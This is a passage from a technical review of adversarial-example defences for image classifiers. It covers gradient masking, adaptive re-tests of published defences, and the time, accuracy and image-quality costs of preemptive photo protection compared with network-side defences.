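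These results don't cover an attacker who has the weights. The trigger redirects the gradient without destroying it, so that attacker can follow the network's own gradient, or read τ from the deployed system and subtract as much of it as the perturbation budget allows.

The method might also make preemptive protection computed on a surrogate less effective. That protection relies on the surrogate and the target network having similar gradients, and the method deliberately makes the target's gradients unusual.

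### The record under adaptive attacks

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose papers claimed resistance to attackers with full access to the network but gave no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence, defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the attack budgets set in the original papers. The other two were forms of adversarial training. One of them, the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack.

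Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three major conferences whose designers had tried such attacks, and got past all of them. No single strategy worked on every defence, and they concluded that nobody can automate this kind of testing. Their work undermined k-WTA, an earlier defence that kept only the largest activations in a layer. Gonçalves and colleagues cite k-WTA as their reason for using a smooth mask in A3.

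*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* covers nine defences, including the anti-adversary layer, that run an optimisation for each input to clean the image or adjust the network. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for five of the others on CIFAR-10, under attacks of size 8/255.

| Defence | Originally reported | Re-tested | Same classifier without it |
|---|---|---|---|
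| Layer that solves a differential equation | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| AID-purifier | 52.7 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| Contrastive purification | 63.8 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Score-based purification | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |

The first three defences made an already robust classifier slightly worse. Score-based purification gave a standard classifier some robustness, though less than half of what its designers had reported. The most useful part of this design is the comparison of the same classifier with and without the defence, because a good score may come entirely from adversarial training.

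Later work has added exceptions to this record without overturning it. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classification. One compression model, Hyperprior, showed typical gradient masking and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks, but models that reconstruct realistic detail lost only a little accuracy. An attack using their true gradients was the most effective or a close second, which suggests that masking was not the main reason they held up. At a perturbation size of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes worked better than the true one, so some masking may appear under larger perturbations.

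### Signs of masked gradients

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, all of which a defender can check:

1. A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps. Compare FGSM with PGD at 100 steps.
2. An attack without gradients does more damage than one with them. With the anti-adversary layer, accuracy was 66.6% under RayS but 79.2% under AutoAttack.
3. Some images survive an attack with an unlimited budget. An attacker who can replace the whole picture should always succeed. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), an iterative attack with no effective limit still left an ordinary ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy, so masking can occur even in a network with no special defence.
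4. Random sampling finds wrong answers that the gradient attack missed. Try at least 100,000 random points within the budget, on a few images.
5. A much larger budget barely increases the attack's success.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that a defence can pass all five checks and still mask its gradients, although researchers have come to treat the checks as sufficient. They are particularly concerned about defences that inject noise.

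If the defence is random, an evaluator can also attack it using the gradient averaged over many draws and see whether accuracy falls, as it did for noise with filtering. If the defence adds a component, an evaluator can compute perturbations on the network without that component and test them on the network that includes it.

By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network it is attacking. A tester who passes its output to a second network to test transfer may therefore be testing mostly unattacked images. For the differential-equation layer in the table above, transferring AutoAttack's output gave 60.9% accuracy, while transferring every perturbation, including the unsuccessful ones, gave 52.2%.

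The same checks are worth running on preemptive defences, because a protected image can have such a low loss that its gradient rounds to zero, even though the defence doesn't change the target network's computation.

### Changing the network or changing the image

The two approaches give the defender and the attacker different things to work with.

| Defence | Who must act | What they must replace | Option for an attacker who knows the defence |
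|---|---|---|---|
| Preemptive perturbation | User or archive owner | The image | Undo most of the protection, if the surrogate is known |
| Anti-adversary layer | Service | Nothing, but it must add the layer | Attack the bare classifier |
| A3 | Service | The network, by retraining | Attack with the module off and on |
| Noise and filtering | Service | The network, by retraining | Average over the noise |
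| Trigger activation | Service | The network, by retraining | Train a similar surrogate, or use the weights |

A defence that changes the network applies to every image it receives, including old photos and images supplied by the attacker. It also leaves no hidden original for the attacker to recover. But the attacker can start from an unprotected image and, with a copy of the system, test attacks against the complete defence. A preemptive defender must process each image before the attacker does, but can then take the label from an untampered image, which the anti-adversary layer cannot do.

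A service could accept protected images and also change its network, but the combined benefit may be smaller than the sum of the two. Noise with a standard deviation of 46/255 is more than five times the size of a typical protective perturbation, and repeated filtering may smooth some of that perturbation away. The defender should measure the protection again on the modified network, using attacks that account for both defences.

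## What protection costs in time, accuracy and image quality

Combining image protection with changes to the network has the drawbacks of both. The user needs computing time and accepts a slightly altered photo. The service needs a robust target model, which takes a lot of computation to train and is usually less accurate on unprotected photos.

### Seconds per image

Wang and colleagues timed several methods on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU. The bi-level method of Moon and colleagues took 33.92 seconds to protect a CIFAR-10 image and 37.84 seconds to protect an ImageNet photo. Wang and colleagues' own method took 0.02 and 0.26 seconds respectively. A5 took 0.01 seconds on CIFAR-10, not counting the time to train its robustifier.

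Wang and colleagues describe their method as 28 to 1,696 times faster than earlier preemptive methods. Both figures match the CIFAR-10 timings for the bi-level method, which takes 33.92 seconds with its usual 100 rounds and 0.56 seconds with two, compared with 0.02 seconds for the new method. The range leaves out A5, which is twice as fast as the new method. The upper figure is also less precise than it looks, because a time that rounds to 0.02 seconds could put the ratio anywhere from about 1,360 to 2,260.

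For ImageNet photos, the bi-level method takes about 146 times as long as the new method. On one A100, protecting an archive of a million photos would take about 72 hours with the new method and 438 days with the bi-level method. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $144 and $21,000 respectively.

### Why small images gain more

The speed-up is larger on CIFAR-10 because the GPU can process many small images at once. For example, the first version of Wang and colleagues' method takes one forward step and two backward steps, each averaging 20 one-step FGSM perturbations that start from different random noise. This requires 60 gradients per image, but the 20 within each step are independent and can be computed in parallel. Only three gradient computations have to run in sequence, compared with 2,100 for the bi-level method.

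If a processor can handle 20 copies of an image as quickly as one, the new method should be 700 times faster (2,100/3). Wang and colleagues measured that ratio on CIFAR-10, where the new method took 0.04 seconds and the older one took 28. If one copy already uses the processor's full capacity, the new method should be only 35 times faster (2,100/60). On ImageNet, they measured 1.3 seconds against 43, a ratio of 33. The two methods used different surrogates, so the close match between estimates and measurements is partly luck, but a defender with a weaker processor should expect a ratio nearer 35 than 700.

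Protection time also depends on the surrogate's size. Replacing PreActResNet-18 with the much larger WideResNet-94-16 raised the time on CIFAR-10 from 0.04 to 0.35 seconds without improving robustness. Average robust accuracy on nine unseen targets was 74.8% with the large surrogate and 77.3% with the small one.

### Phones and laptops

None of these timings comes from a phone or an ordinary laptop, where a user's software would normally run. Liang and Pun write that sharpening is efficient "even on commodity CPUs", but they give no timing. The operation count supports this claim, since sharpening a 224-by-224 photo takes about 1.4 million multiplications, a tiny fraction of the number needed to classify it.

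For the gradient methods, protection time can be roughly estimated from the time a device takes to classify one photo with the surrogate. Each gradient requires a forward pass, which is one classification, and a backward pass, which takes at least as long. The 60 gradients in the first version of Wang and colleagues' method therefore take about as long as 120 classifications. On a phone that classifies a photo in 0.05 seconds, that version would take about 6 seconds and the bi-level method three and a half minutes.

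On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues also tried one FGSM perturbation per step instead of 20, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. This saved no time on the A100, but on a phone it could cut the work by 95%, reducing the time in the same example to about 0.3 seconds. Using PGD in each step raised the time on the A100 from 0.04 to 0.8 seconds and left robust accuracy at 85.9%.

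The phone also has to store the surrogate and the labelling classifier. At four bytes per weight, a PreActResNet-18 surrogate takes up about 44 megabytes and a WideResNet-94-16 surrogate about 1.4 gigabytes.

### Training the robust networks

Gradient-based protection works best when both the target and the surrogate are robust models. Training these models takes the most time, but the time per image does not include it.

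Ordinary training computes one gradient each time it uses an image. Adversarial training with a ten-step PGD attack computes eleven, ten for the attack and one to update the weights. A typical run of 110 passes through the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images therefore takes about 60 million gradients. Wang and colleagues' first version could protect a million images with the same number of gradients. Training the strongest robust models takes far more computation because they are much larger.

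Fast adversarial training replaces the PGD attack with one FGSM step, so each image needs only two gradients. This can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the one-step attack but suddenly loses its robustness to stronger ones. *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) compares several variants on a ResNet-18. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results in per cent, for attacks of 8/255. The first two columns come from the training checkpoint that best resisted a ten-step PGD attack.

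| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.32 | 48.68 | 48.93 |
| One step from random noise | 76.05 | 46.14 | 0.00 |
| One step from shared perturbations | 79.50 | 49.18 | 49.19 |

In the second row, clean accuracy rose to 88.72% by the end of training, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the collapse. The last row shows Pan and colleagues' own method, which starts each one-step attack from one of 50 stored perturbations, chosen to suit the image. This makes the attack harder to resist. An earlier method stored a separate perturbation for every training image, which took much more memory.

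Pan and colleagues estimate that this family of methods is about 3.6 times faster than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, their version matched PGD training under AutoAttack but lost 2.8 points of clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it did better than PGD training on both measures, but another fast variant that had been stable on CIFAR-10 ended with no robustness. A developer who uses fast training should save checkpoints and run a multi-step attack on each one. A surrogate whose training had collapsed would probably protect images as poorly as a standard model does.

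One of Wang and colleagues' nine targets was trained with the method in the second row, with training evidently stopped before it collapsed. Protection raised this target's robust accuracy from 42.4% to 61.2%, removing 33% of its failures, compared with an average of 44% across the nine targets. Training that takes little compute can therefore produce a usable target, though a weaker one.

Many defenders can avoid training by downloading a robust model from RobustBench, provided they use a standard set of classes such as that of CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A service with its own tags would have to train or at least adapt a model, and so would whoever supplies the surrogate.

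### When a trained generator pays off

A5 replaces most of the computation per image with one-off training. Frosio and Kautz note that even interval bounds, the less computationally demanding option, add a forward and a backward pass to every step of the classifier's certified training, and that a new classifier needs a new robustifier.

The same choice arises when people alter photos so that image generators cannot learn to imitate the person in them. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) points out that optimising each photo separately requires more computation as the number of photos grows, while a network trained once can protect new ones in a single step. It also notes that optimising a perturbation to survive compression and purification adds computation for every image.

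The time a generator saves in a preemptive defence depends on how slow the alternative is. If a generator takes three days to train and saves 0.25 seconds per photo compared with Wang and colleagues' method, it would need to process about a million photos to make up for its training time. Compared with the bi-level method, it would need about 7,000.

### Accuracy on protected and unprotected photos

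Wang and colleagues' method usually raises clean accuracy on protected photos because of the better labels. If a service adopts a robust target model, clean accuracy falls on everyone else's photos, because the service uses that model for all photos.

One robust ResNet-18 in these tests classified 86.6% of unprotected CIFAR-10 images correctly and 92.7% of protected ones. If one upload in ten were protected, a service using this model would have an overall accuracy of about 87.2%. The standard ResNet-56 in the earlier tests reached 94.3% without protection. A service with few protected uploads would therefore lose about seven percentage points of accuracy by using the robust model, mostly for users who get no benefit from it. The loss is smaller with the best robust models. WideResNet-94-16 classifies 93.9% of unprotected images correctly, but it needs much more computation.

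Sharpening doesn't require the service to change its model, so its small accuracy cost falls only on the sharpened photos.

### How visible the changes are

Wang and colleagues measured image quality with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images. Identical images score 1, and protected images averaged 0.962 against the originals in the first version of the paper. They also used LPIPS, which compares the activations that two images produce in a trained network and agrees better with human judgement than SSIM does. On both measures, protected images were about as close to the originals as attacked images were, and often slightly closer.

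In a study with 20 people, participants judged 6 of 100 protected images to be degraded, compared with 20 of 100 attacked images. The failures were on plain textures, which have little detail to hide the perturbation.

The SSIM formula shows the same weakness. If the average brightness stays the same, the score for a window is

(2σₓᵧ + C) / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + C)

where σₓ² and σᵧ² are the variances of the original and protected pixels, σₓᵧ is their covariance, and C is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for pixel values from 0 to 1. Suppose the protection moves every pixel up or down by 8/255 at random. In a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, the score is about 0.99. In a perfectly flat window, such as a clear sky, it is about 0.48. A high average can therefore include photos with visible blotches.

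Comparing protected photos with attacked images is also lenient, since users will compare them with the originals. With only 100 images, the true share of degraded photos could be from about 3% to 12%. In an archive of a million photos, that is tens of thousands of visibly worse pictures, and the owner can't safely keep the originals next to them. Software could reduce the problem by checking flat areas after protection and lowering the budget there, though this would make the protection somewhat less robust.

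A larger defence budget, such as the 32/255 used for A5's headline CIFAR-10 results, makes the changes to an image easier to see. Liang and Pun argue that sharpening avoids this problem because it is meant to make pictures look better. That is reasonable at low strength, but sharpening also amplifies grain, and not every user wants crisper edges.

Wang and colleagues cropped ImageNet photos to 224 by 224 pixels before protecting them, but a phone photo often has 12 million pixels. If the user uploads only a protected 224-by-224 version, the photo loses far more quality than it would from any perturbation. The alternative is to protect the full-size photo so that the perturbation survives when the service shrinks it. This requires guessing how the service resizes photos and testing whether the protection still works afterwards.

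### Combining protection with other defences

The first two rows of the table show Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The last row shows results for sharpening on four adversarially trained ImageNet models under transferred attacks, calculated from the attack success rates that Liang and Pun report.

| Existing defence | Robust accuracy alone | With preemptive protection | Failures removed |
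|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, WideResNet-94-16 | 77.1 | 88.1 | 48 |
| DiffPure on a standard WideResNet-28-10 | 87.5 | 93.3 | 46 |
| Adversarial training, with sharpening | 87.9 | 89.7 | 15 |

The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper also gives the time and accuracy for each combination on ImageNet. The target was the robust model Swin-L, and the attack was AutoAttack, with an l-infinity budget of 4/255 or an l2 budget of 2.

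| Defence added to Swin-L | Seconds per image | Clean | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 93.0 | 67.0 | 59.5 |
| DiffPure | 1.2 | 88.8 | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| Preemptive protection | 1.3 | 95.1 | 77.1 | 67.4 |
| Both | 2.5 | 93.3 | 82.9 | 87.6 |

Under l2, purification adds 19.9 points and protection adds 7.9. Combining them adds 28.1, about the sum of their separate gains. Protection also makes up for the clean accuracy that purification loses.

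A user has to protect a photo only once, but a service that relies on purification has to purify every photo before each classification, including photos that nobody has attacked. *MOAT* (2026), which proposes a lightweight defence for vision transformers, reports that one diffusion-based purifier uses 594 billion operations per image. That is 131 times as many as the small transformer DeiT-Small uses.

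The purification results would be much less impressive if the attack ignored the purifier. Wang and colleagues don't mention adapting the attack to DiffPure in describing their tests, and their results suggest they didn't. DiffPure adds random noise, so if the attack had gone through the purifier, the averaged form of AutoAttack should have lowered accuracy clearly more than the standard form. Instead, accuracy with DiffPure was about the same under both, at 73.7% (standard) and 73.8% (averaged) on ImageNet, and 75.8% and 76.2% on CIFAR-10.

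The 87.5% for a standard model is also suspiciously high, about ten points above the figure for the robust WideResNet-94-16. Score-based purification, a related defence, lost more than half of its reported robust accuracy in the adaptive re-tests described earlier.

The 93.3% for the combination should therefore be read as a result against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier. The 88.1% for protection on a robust model is more reliable, because the attack used the gradients of the whole system that processed the image. Before relying on purification, a service should repeat the test with an attack that starts from the protected image and includes the purifier in every gradient.
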